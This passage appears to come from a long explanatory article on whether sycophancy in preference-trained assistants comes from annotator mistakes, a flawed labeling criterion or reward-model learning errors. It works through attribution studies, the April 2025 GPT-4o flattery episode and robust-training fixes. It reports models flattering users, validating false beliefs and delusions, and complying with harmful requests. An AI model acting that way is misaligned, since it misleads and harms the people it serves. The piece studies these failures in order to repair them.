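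|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 70% | – | – |
| Annotators | 62% | 8 points | Learning error |
| Experts, original criterion | 35% | 27 points | Annotator error |
| Experts, revised criterion | 10% | 25 points | Objective misspecification |

Annotator error and the criterion contribute about equally, and the reward model adds relatively little. The last 10% has no assigned cause. In those pairs, experts may have made mistakes, the revised criterion may still be incomplete, or agreement may have been reasonable.

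The calculation assumes experts are right. Suppose they share a misconception and wrongly prefer the agreeing response in the same 10% of pairs both times. The correct figures would then be 25% and 0%, and annotator error would account for 37 points instead of 27. If they made those mistakes only under the original criterion, annotator error would still be 37 points, but the criterion's share would fall from 25 to 15.

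It also assumes that experts and annotators read the original criterion in the same way. If they understand a word such as "helpful" differently, some of the 27 points come from the wording rather than from annotators' mistakes.

The reward model's figure has to measure the same thing as the annotators' figure. If 62% of annotators preferred the agreeing response in every pair, an accurate reward model would score that response higher in 100% of pairs. A developer who compared the two percentages would wrongly infer a 38-point learning error. Comparing the reward model with the majority verdict on each pair avoids this problem. Using the majority verdict also removes most random slips, so the 27 points mainly measure systematic error.

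An 8-point gap is a net figure, so the reward model and the annotators could disagree on as few as 8% of pairs, or on as many as 68% if most of the disagreements cancel out. If they disagreed on 30%, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 3 to 13 points. With only 100 pairs, the interval would include zero.

The split also depends on which change is made first. Suppose the ordinary annotators relabeled the pairs under the revised criterion and still preferred agreement in 50% of them. Revising the criterion would then account for 12 points and replacing the annotators with experts for 40. Neither split is wrong, because a better criterion helps more when the people applying it can recognize a false claim, so part of the effect comes from making both changes together. Developers who can afford it should collect labels for all four combinations of annotators and criteria.

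### Finding patterns that nobody suspected

An audit like this must start from a suspected behavior. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues search a preference dataset for patterns without choosing any in advance.

They first convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct each difference from a few reusable features. Theirs has 32 features but uses only about four for a typical pair, which pushes each feature to represent a common way in which responses differ.

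Next, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". To check the description, another model reads other pairs and marks which response fits it better. The researchers keep the feature only if these marks correlate with its measured strength.

The features at this stage are called measurable preferences, meaning differences between responses that the dataset could show a preference about. If both responses in every pair endorse the user's belief, no set of labels can show whether people prefer responses that correct the user. Developers can therefore check a dataset's coverage before paying anyone to label it.

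Two datasets with the same instructions can differ greatly in coverage. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked people to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether they engage with the question. Community Alignment had one model write four responses with diverse values, and these differ more in content, such as whether they discuss social justice.

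The labels come in at the last step, which estimates expressed preferences, or what annotators actually favored. For each feature, the researchers fit

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

A positive feature value means A has more of the feature than B. α is a constant, and γ adjusts for people's preference for longer or shorter answers. If β is 0.5 and the responses are otherwise even, increasing the feature by one standard deviation raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 62%. The reported results are the average change in a response's chance of winning when it has the feature.

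| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in chance of winning | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 points | 16% |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual roleplay or descriptions | −14 points | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 points | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points | 23% |
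| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 points | 13% |

LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and HH-RLHF thus contain opposite preferences about refusals. Many of the refusals that lost in LMArena were correct responses to toxic requests, and the winning response was often unsafe. Movva and colleagues call these labels misaligned, and reversing up to 1,000 of them made a reward model much safer. But a visitor who wanted the unsafe answer and voted for it made no mistake. The vote correctly records what the visitor wanted, which is the wrong training target for a developer who wants a safe assistant.

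The sustainability result could easily cause a learning error, in which a reward model learns to penalize sustainability even where it is relevant. Three-quarters of Community Alignment's annotators place themselves at the political center or left, so hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to explain why they rejected responses that brought up sustainability. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked, so the annotators were right to reject those responses.

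The method can also help find honest disagreement if the data identifies each annotator. In Community Alignment, responses written in paragraphs instead of bullet points were 48 points less likely to win, but the researchers estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. A single reward model would treat that minority's labels as noise.

With about four features per pair, the method recovered roughly two-thirds of an ordinary reward model's advantage over guessing. Its features matched 60% of the reasons annotators wrote down, compared with 33% for randomly chosen features.

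The features correlate with people's choices, but Movva and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure any feature caused a preference, because their regression controls for length but not for everything else that accompanies the feature. For example, annotators may prefer responses that avoid expressing uncertainty because those responses contain more useful facts. The distinction between correlation and cause matters a great deal for deciding whether annotators made a mistake, but less for predicting a learning error, since a reward model can learn a correlate as easily as a cause.

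The method would probably also miss the antibiotics problem as the researchers applied it. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, and their embeddings represent the responses without the user's prompt, so agreement with a user's false belief is hard to identify.

### Tracing a behavior to training examples

Influence functions approach the problem from the other end, by estimating which training pairs made a model behave as it does. The developer first chooses validation pairs that show the desired behavior. The influence of training pair i is then

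influence(i) = −g(validation) · H⁻¹ g(i)

Here g(i) is the gradient of pair i's training penalty, which describes how that penalty changes with the model's parameters. g(validation) is the same gradient for the validation pairs, and H describes how sharply the overall training penalty curves. The formula estimates how much the penalty on the validation pairs would rise if pair i counted slightly more in training, so a positive value means that the pair hurts performance on them.

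Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested influence functions on 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. They flipped about 4% of the labels to favor sycophantic responses and used 171 validation pairs with helpful, objective answers. The method ranked a randomly chosen flipped label as more harmful than an unflipped one 71% of the time, and 80% when the flips favored long responses. Guessing would score 50%, and other statistical methods scored about 60%.

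Reviewers then checked the original labels for real errors. Of the 100 labels with the most harmful influence on a preference for concise answers, they judged 47 wrong, 38 correct and 15 to be ties. Of 100 random labels, they judged 13 wrong. Correct labels can also push a reward model toward long answers, so a harmful influence doesn't show that a label is an annotator error.

The choice of validation pairs largely determines what the method finds. If experts label these pairs under the original criterion, a flagged training label may be an annotator error. If they use a revised criterion, the flagged labels will also include some that were correct under the original one. When Min and colleagues took validation pairs from a different dataset, their score for detecting flipped labels fell to 62%.

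In another experiment, they simulated an expert, Alice, and a non-expert, Bob, who saw the same ratings of each response's correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity but weighted them differently. Influence functions helped to move Bob's weights closer to Alice's. But Bob never misjudged a response, and the method would have corrected him in the same way if his weights had reflected different tastes or instructions. The correction therefore doesn't show whether the disagreement came from annotator error.

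Finding harmful pairs is useful only if removing them changes the model. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) removed the worst 10% of about 8,500 comparisons between summaries. Accuracy rose by 1.5%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

An approach that needs less compute compares activations, the numbers inside a model as it processes text. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, studied OLMo 2 7B, which had learned during preference training to comply with some harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The researchers measured how activations differed between the new, compliant responses and the earlier refusals, then looked for training pairs whose preferred and rejected responses showed a similar difference in activations.

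Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and retraining cut the harmful behavior by 63%, and swapping their labels instead cut it by 78%. Processing the data cost about $30. A gradient-based method cost $320 and an AI judge cost $500, and both worked less well. *Concept Influence* (2026) similarly found that simple activation-based methods performed about as well as influence functions and ran more than ten times faster.

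Retraining gives good evidence that those pairs caused the behavior. Without knowing the labeling criterion, we can't take the result of swapping as a sign that many were mislabeled, although Goodfire does. In one of the pairs, the preferred response was a poem mocking a public figure's looks and the rejected one was a refusal. If the criterion was to follow the user's instructions, the label was correct.

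In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, the same method removed the 60,000 most suspicious pairs but did not reduce sycophancy. If a habit comes from a slight difference in nearly every pair, removing a small set of pairs won't eliminate it.

Rosser and Lee had similar trouble with supervised fine-tuning in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They tried to remove seven behaviors from a small version of OLMo 3 by deleting the 10% or 25% of examples that various methods ranked as most responsible. For most behaviors, with refusal the main exception, this worked no better than deleting random examples. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet the model produced such phrases as often as before after the researchers deleted the top 10%.

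The methods did much better when the researchers planted the cause. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which can make a model misbehave more widely, with 6,000 harmless ones. Deleting the half that an AI judge identified as the cause cut the rate of misaligned answers from 19% to zero, while an influence-based method did little better than random deletion. Success with planted errors, as in the tests by Min and colleagues, is therefore weak evidence that a method can trace naturally occurring behaviors. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already acquired many of these behaviors and that almost any chat training would bring them out.

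Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because the model produces its own training examples during training. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, rewarded a small model for answering one nonsense word with another, then tested whether attribution methods could find the responses that caused this behavior. The methods picked out training steps that contained those responses more than four times as often as chance, but ranking the steps by the size of their gradients, with no reference to the behavior, worked about as well. Attempts to identify individual responses gave different answers when Nautiyal repeated the training, and sometimes when the same model generated new responses.

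Deleting examples and retraining gave a much clearer result. In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing the rewarded responses lowered the rate of the planted behavior by 15 to 35 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of other responses had no effect.

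## Was the flattering GPT-4o of April 2025 a labeling failure or an objective failure?

Most of the public evidence suggests an objective failure. OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly to win users' approval, which doesn't capture everything the company wanted from the model. But OpenAI hasn't published the data needed to rule out mistaken ratings, and some of the sycophancy predated the April 2025 update.

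### The update and the rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account. OpenAI trained GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, with several reward signals at once. These included whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the Model Spec (the company's written principles for its models), and whether users liked it.

In the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

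Before the launch, tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic, the small number of users given the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched it.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about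 a day.

OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and adds that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment and said that each change may have contributed. Its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had given a simpler explanation, that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

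The posts don't make clear how new the thumbs signal was. In the first, OpenAI describes thumbs ratings as a routine part of how it teaches its models. In the second, it describes the reward signal as an addition. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) expressed surprise at this in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, because OpenAI had been collecting the ratings for a couple of years. Both statements could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings less directly.

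### Did users misjudge the answers?

A thumbs-up rates a single answer instead of comparing two, and users are given no written criterion for it. A user who believes unearned praise and gives it a thumbs-up has made an annotator error only if a thumbs-up means "this was good advice" and not just "I liked this".

Some users clearly believed what ChatGPT told them. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a corporate recruiter in Toronto whom ChatGPT convinced that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet. If people approved of such answers because they believed them, they would presumably have withdrawn their approval on learning the truth. But cases like this don't show how common the mistake was among the ratings OpenAI used. The April version was also the default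 for only a few days, so it can hardly account for most of the harm the investigation found over that spring and summer.

Some experimental evidence suggests that flattery distorts people's judgment. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes two experiments in which people who received sycophantic answers were more likely to think they were right, less likely to say they should apologize, and more likely to say they would use the model again.

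Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, two had instructions to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the ordinary version had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer to factual questions, accuracy was 82% for the accuracy-first version, 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the strongly sycophantic version. About 400 participants then discussed policy questions with one of the versions or got its feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the ordinary version.

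Participants put less trust in the version that was hardest to talk out of a correct answer. This looks like a misjudgment, but the policy questions had no correct answers, and participants never saw the accuracy scores. The ratings for respect and satisfaction are reports of how participants felt, and there is no reason to think they were wrong.

Neither sycophantic version was rated significantly higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on one benchmark. But with only about 50 people per version in each study, Naveed and Fain could easily have missed a small preference for flattery. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time of the April update, so a much smaller preference could show up in their ratings, and training could then amplify it.

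### Did users answer the wrong question correctly?

On the second reading, users accurately reported that they liked an answer, and OpenAI was wrong to treat that as a measure of how good the answer was for them. The A/B test fits this reading. According to four employees who spoke to the New York Times, users preferred the April version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. The version was known internally as HH.

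The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the intended objective included something that the thumbs signal didn't measure. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss it. If they are right, OpenAI had a more specific warning before the launch than testers' feeling that something was off.

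The explanation suggested in OpenAI's first post, that the feedback was too short-term, is less clear, because users began complaining right away, before any long-term effect could have appeared. The people who complained may have had different tastes from those who clicked thumbs-up. Or they may have changed their minds after seeing ChatGPT praise other people's bad ideas in the same terms as their own, which would support the first reading.

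*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users complained that the new model didn't behave like the one they had become attached to, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. They missed a different version from HH, but their complaints show that some users' affection for a model can last for months.

Lasting satisfaction may also be a poor guide to people's interests. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Their problems may have led to the heavy use rather than resulted from it. Either way, a reward for bringing people back every day would have counted these users as successes.

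All of this assumes that OpenAI didn't want a flattering model. Eight US states that sued the company in October 2026 allege otherwise. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and increase engagement. If engagement had been the real objective, HH would have met it, at least until the backlash.

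Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, rejects the idea that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose. He calls the episode a training and evaluation error and says the people who shape models' behavior at the leading companies aren't thinking about increasing retention. That may be true of the researchers, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the rate at which users returned had become an important measure for the product team. If a company chooses between versions by a measure that flattery improves, its objective is misspecified, even if its principles discourage flattery and nobody intended the result.

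### Was the mixture at fault?

OpenAI's longer post mostly supports a third reading, in which each signal was acceptable but the combination was wrong. In an invented example, the primary signal scores correcting a mistaken user one point higher than agreeing, while the thumbs signal scores agreeing 1.5 points higher than correcting. The model starts out agreeing 20% of the time, and β is 3.

| Thumbs signal's share of the total weight | Overall lead | Agreement after training |
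|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 point for correcting | 1% |
| 20% | 0.5 points for correcting | 5% |
| 50% | 0.25 points for agreeing | 35% |

The ratings and the two signals are the same in every row. A developer who tested the model with the thumbs signal at 20% might well find its effect tolerable.

Several small changes can add up in the same way. Suppose correcting the user scores one point higher than agreeing, and the thumbs signal, memory and fresher data each cut that lead by 0.4 points. Any two would leave correcting ahead by 0.2 points, but all three would put agreeing ahead by 0.2. This would explain how each change could look harmless when tested separately.

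But weighting can't produce sycophancy unless something in the mixture favors it. In the first example, the thumbs signal favored agreement at every weight, and the weight only determined how much that mattered. The third reading therefore doesn't replace the other two, because even if OpenAI gave the thumbs signal too much weight, we would still need to know why it favored flattery.

Lambert thinks OpenAI trained a reward model to predict thumbs ratings and then optimized too hard against it. If so, part of the problem may also have been a learning error, as when the model trained on thumbs-up ratings from Instagram and WhatsApp learned to favor flattery.

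Memory is another plausible contributor, unrelated to the ratings. OpenAI said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points on average. Earlier conversation also raised it, even when the conversation came from a different person. None of this shows what memory did in GPT-4o.

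Later reporting raises a bigger problem for any explanation that rests on the April changes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, a March update known internally as GG, was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. If the thumbs signal was new in April, something else made GG sycophantic.

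### The tests that would have decided it

OpenAI could have tested whether users misjudged the answers by showing those who approved of flattering answers an independent assessment of their idea or claim, then counting how many withdrew their approval. Experts could then have judged the answers that users still approved of against the Model Spec, to see what the users' approval didn't account for.

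OpenAI could have examined the mixture by retraining GPT-4o with every combination of the three changes it named, eight versions in all, and then varying the weight of the thumbs signal. It could also have looked for a learning error by comparing the thumbs signal's scores with users' own choices between pairs of answers that differed only in how flattering they were.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports a test of this kind for a different habit, its models' repeated mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without these words. One reward signal stood out because it tended to score the answers containing them higher in 76% of the datasets. It was meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI removed the reward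 and filtered the words out of its training data.

Neither of the GPT-4o posts contains a comparable result. OpenAI didn't publish how often users approved of flattering answers, how much weight each signal had, how the signals scored flattery, or how large HH's lead was in the A/B test. It also didn't publish sycophancy rates for HH and GG, or results from retraining without the thumbs signal. The employees who investigated told the New York Times that the cause was the weight given to exchanges that users liked. Their account is more definite than the posts, but it includes no figures.

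More evidence may come out in court. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on topics including sycophancy and user retention.

### What the remedies assume

OpenAI announced its first remedies within days and added others over the following months. Each remedy makes sense only if a particular part of the process was at fault.

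| Remedy | Cause it presupposes |
|---|---|
| Restore the earlier version | Something in the April update, whichever change it was |
| Give more weight to long-term satisfaction | Ratings were accurate but too short-sighted |
| Test for sycophancy and let the results block a launch | No particular cause in training, but a gap in testing |
| Give expert testers more say | User approval misses things that experts notice |
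| Let users choose among personalities | Users honestly disagree about the best behavior |
| Penalize sycophancy during training | The reward left it out or gave it too little weight |

Most of these remedies treat user approval as incomplete or badly weighted. OpenAI does not propose in either post to check whether individual ratings were mistaken, the obvious step if it believed users had misjudged the answers. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had changed how it used feedback and was trying to measure long-term usefulness, not just whether a user liked an answer in the moment.

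The last remedy in the table has the clearest results. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the score on a fixed set of conversations fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. The GPT-4o in this comparison no longer had the April update, so considerable sycophancy remained after OpenAI undid the update. But GPT-5 was a new model with many other changes, and a penalty on sycophancy can reduce it whatever caused it.

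In October 2025, OpenAI went further in relying on experts' judgment instead of users' for conversations with people in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts that cut responses falling short of the desired behavior by 65 to 80%. This remedy is consistent with either of the first two readings, since a person in distress may misjudge what will help or may want something else.

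The choice of personalities is evidence for the opposite view. That same month, Altman announced that ChatGPT would again be able to act like a friend for users who wanted it to. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the head of ChatGPT warned employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

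## How does the diagnosis change the fix?

Each cause needs a different repair, and some repairs make the other causes worse. Random errors are the easiest to fix, because independent slips average out when developers collect more labels from the same annotators. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that more data is unlikely to resolve uncertainty about human preferences, which is true of shared false beliefs and honest disagreement but not of random errors.

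### Correcting for random flips

Developers can also change the training penalty. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive a version that corrects for labels flipping at a known rate e:

robust penalty = [(1 − e) × penalty for the recorded label − e × penalty for the opposite label] / (1 − 2e)

Suppose the model scores the answer that corrects the user about antibiotics one point higher than the answer that agrees. The ordinary penalty is 0.31 for a label that favors the correction and 1.31 for a label that favors agreement. With e at 20%, the robust penalties are −0.02 and 1.65. If the correction is the right choice and a fifth of the labels have flipped, the average robust penalty is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65, or 0.31, which equals the ordinary penalty when every label is correct.

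The averages match at every score gap, so with enough data the model learns the same gaps it would have learned from clean labels. A one-point gap that random flips would have shrunk to 0.57 returns to one point. But the method removes only this distortion, so developers still need more labels than they would without random flips.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO by training a small model to write positive film reviews after flipping 40% of the labels. A sentiment classifier gave the reviews an average score of 0.88 after ordinary DPO and 0.99 after robust DPO, the same as after DPO on clean labels. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found no such benefit on HH-RLHF, even though robust DPO was given the true rate of added flips. With 40% of labels flipped, the model trained with robust DPO beat a reference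 response 79.7% of the time, compared with 79.6% for ordinary DPO. The results may differ because the film-review experiment used only pairs with a clear winner, whereas HH-RLHF already contained close calls and an unknown number of mistakes.

The formula assumes that every label is equally likely to flip, whatever the responses contain. Suppose 60% of annotators believe antibiotics cure the flu and choose the answer that says so. With e set to 20%, the robust penalty fits a preference of (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.60, or 67%, and widens the wrong answer's lead from 0.4 to 0.7 points. The true error rate on these pairs is 60%, so correcting the errors would require reversing the majority preference, and no value of e below one half can do that.

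Setting e too high also does damage. *PORT* (2026) motivates robust training by citing labeling errors in 20 to 40% of annotations, although that range comes mostly from disagreement between judges. Suppose a developer relies on that range and sets e to 30%. If 73% of labels favor one answer, the robust penalty trains the model toward a preference of 108%. No finite gap can produce that, so training keeps widening the gap.

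Nishimori and colleagues avoid having to know e by using a symmetric loss, meaning a penalty ℓ for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) always equals the same constant K. Here z is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. One example is 1 / (1 + e^z), where e is the usual mathematical constant, which gives 0.27 at z = 1 and 0.73 at z = −1. If a share f of labels flips, the average penalty becomes

(1 − f) × ℓ(z) + f × ℓ(−z) = (1 − 2f) × ℓ(z) + f × K

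Flipped labels rescale the penalty and add a constant, so the same scores still minimize it. The tradeoff is that the method recovers only the ranking of responses, not the size of the gaps between them. With 40% of labels flipped, the method raised the win rate from 79.6% to 82.1% on the HH-RLHF dataset and from 55.5% to 60.7% on UltraFeedback.

Nishimori and colleagues also aim to cover one-sided errors, such as an annotator always preferring GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's. They show that randomly swapping the order of the two responses balances the error rates for the first and second positions. But the swapped labels still favor GPT-4's style, which a reward model can learn. They acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover errors that depend on the particular responses.

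### Treating bad labels as outliers

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, assume that most labels are sound and a few are badly wrong. Their method, R3M, gives each pair its own adjustment δ:

P(recorded choice) = sigmoid(score gap + δ)

A positive δ accounts for a surprising label without changing the scores. Training charges λ × δ for using it, which keeps most adjustments at zero. At each step, the best value is

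δ = max(0, log(1/λ − 1) − score gap)

With λ at 0.5, the logarithm is zero, so a label that fits the current scores gets no adjustment, while one that contradicts them by three points gets a δ of 3. In ordinary training, the second label would have 95% of the maximum influence on the scores. R3M limits this to 50%.

On HH-RLHF, a model trained with R3M beat its starting model 64% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary DPO, as judged by Claude 3. R3M flagged 1.2% of the dataset's labels as outliers, whereas Cleanlab flagged 39%. The choice of λ largely determines how many labels R3M flags, so the 1.2%, like Cleanlab's 39%, isn't a measured error rate.

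Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M recovers the true reward if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. A steady error rate of 20% doesn't meet that condition. They also tested content-dependent errors on simulated robots. When they reversed the labels on the quarter of pairs with the clearest difference, robots trained with R3M earned only 16 to 26% as much as robots trained on the true reward, although ordinary training did even worse. R3M helped modestly when simulated annotators focused mostly on the end of each attempt, so it can reduce some systematic errors.

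It can also strengthen them, because it treats labels that contradict the scores learned so far as likely errors. If 60% of annotators share the false belief about antibiotics, the correct labels from the other 40% look like outliers. With λ at 0.5, R3M would widen the wrong answer's lead from 0.4 to 0.7 points, just as the robust penalty does with e at 20%.

*PLC-DPO* (2026) weighs whether each pair is clean, flipped or tied. In tests with a small model, it did better than the other methods when researchers flipped 5 to 30% of the labels. Those flips were random, so the result doesn't show that the method can correct a false belief.

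### When annotators share a mistake

To repair systematic errors, developers need information that the annotators didn't have. The most direct way to get it is to have experts relabel the affected pairs under the original criterion. The table compares relabeling with the usual remedies for noise, in a case where 60% of annotators believe in antibiotics. As before, the assistant starts out agreeing 20% of the time, and β is 3.

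| Repair | Score gap | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 for agreeing | 46% |
| More labels from similar annotators | 0.4 for agreeing | 46% |
| Robust penalty with e at 20% | 0.7 for agreeing | 67% |
| Majority vote of eleven annotators per pair | 1.1 for agreeing | 88% |
| Experts correct a random half of the pairs | 0.8 for correcting | 2% |

These figures apply when experts make no mistakes and developers know which pairs the false belief affects. The second condition is often harder to meet.

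Developers can instead give ordinary annotators better ways to check answers, such as web search, a full log of what the assistant did, or an AI critic. OpenAI's critics caught substantially more planted bugs than its contractors did. But if every annotator relies on the same critic, they will all miss whatever it misses, and their agreement will make the labels look reliable. Developers also have to repeat the checks as the model changes, since training can make wrong answers more convincing.

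If the criterion was flawed, expert relabeling wastes money, because experts will apply the same instructions more faithfully. If the annotators honestly disagreed, relabeling replaces their tastes with the experts'.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that developers could also reduce the bias by having one group of people write the prompts and another label the responses. Suppose 10% of people believe that antibiotics cure the flu. Nearly everyone who writes a prompt asserting this belongs to that 10%, so if the writers also label the responses, nearly all the labels on those prompts may be wrong. If other people label the responses, only about 10% of them will share the belief.

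This is a conjecture, and it applies only to people who favor their own beliefs. A stranger who wants to spare the user's feelings may still choose the agreeing answer, and changing the labeler won't correct a misconception that most people hold. Separating the roles also has a drawback if developers want to know what users like, because a stranger can't report the user's tastes.

### Penalizing agreement directly

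When developers can't correct the labels, they can correct the scores. Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty from every response that agrees with a user's false belief:

penalty = max(0, (1/β) × log(M₁ / M₀))

M₁ is the average of e^(β × score) over the starting model's agreeing responses, and M₀ is the same average over its correcting responses. If every agreeing response leads by 0.4 points, the penalty is 0.4 and cancels the lead. The assistant still agrees 20% of the time after training.

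When scores vary more, the right penalty depends on β. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% score 5. The penalty is 0.59 at β = 0.2 but zero at β = 1, because at β = 1 the few high-scoring corrections already outweigh the agreeing responses.

Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty changes the trained model as little as possible while preventing agreement from rising above its starting rate. It doesn't reduce agreement below that rate, so a model that was sycophantic before preference training stays sycophantic. Calculating a penalty for each prompt would take too much computation, so they propose a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. This controls average agreement, but agreement could still rise on some prompts.

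They didn't test the penalty themselves, but they cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

The method needs a reliable detector of agreement, which could be an AI judge, a small trained classifier or a probe of the model's activations. Agreement can be hard to detect because users often imply their views, and a response can endorse a view by omission. Under strong optimization, the model may also learn forms of agreement that the detector misses. Developers also have to identify which beliefs are false, or they will penalize the model for agreeing with users who are right.

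Because the penalty acts on the scores, it works whether agreeing answers score higher because of the annotators, the criterion or a learning error, so developers can use it before they have a diagnosis. But it leaves the underlying error in place. Suppose a user with the flu asks what to take, without mentioning antibiotics. A reward model trained on the mistaken labels may still favor an answer that recommends antibiotics, and the penalty doesn't apply because the user expressed no belief.

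### Changing the question

If annotators followed instructions that left out accuracy, developers need to rewrite the instructions and relabel the pairs for which the new version would change the preferred response. Keeping the old labels alongside the new ones would train the reward model on two conflicting standards.

Developers can also ask separate questions, such as which answer is more accurate and which is warmer, and train a reward model on each. Suppose the agreeing answer about antibiotics leads by one point on warmth and trails by two on accuracy. It gets the higher combined score only if warmth has more than two-thirds of the weight. If developers later find that the weights were wrong, they can change them without collecting new labels. They can't do this if they asked only which answer is better, because each annotator has already combined the two qualities in their own way.

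A new rule can do harm if the old criterion was sound. Annotators who missed false claims under instructions to put accuracy first will go on missing them. If developers respond by telling them to avoid answers that agree with the user, they may start rejecting such answers even when the user is right, and the assistant may learn to contradict people.

Movva and colleagues tried a much easier form of relabeling on LMArena, where voters often preferred unsafe responses to refusals. They reversed the labels on up to 1,000 pairs with the strongest contrast between an unsafe response and a refusal, then trained a reward model on the modified data.

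The reward model's accuracy on the safety questions in the RewardBench 2 test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, which the researchers report as a 37% gain, meaning percentage points. Guessing would score 25%, which means that the original votes had taught the model to favor unsafe answers. The corrected model still got more than half the questions wrong. Its accuracy in other areas, including mathematics and following instructions, didn't change significantly.

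The reversal mostly overruled sincere preferences, so asking more careful voters the same question would have produced similar labels. The new labels record the developer's judgment instead, but nobody reconsidered the pairs individually under a new criterion. If some of the 1,000 refusals were unnecessary, reversing their labels taught the reward model to favor needless refusals.

The distinction between error and overruled preference matters more when the votes are used to rank models. Movva and colleagues recalculated LMArena's ratings with the reversed labels, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. The new ranking is a better measure of what people prefer only if the original votes were mistakes rather than sincere preferences.

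### Adding the missing comparisons

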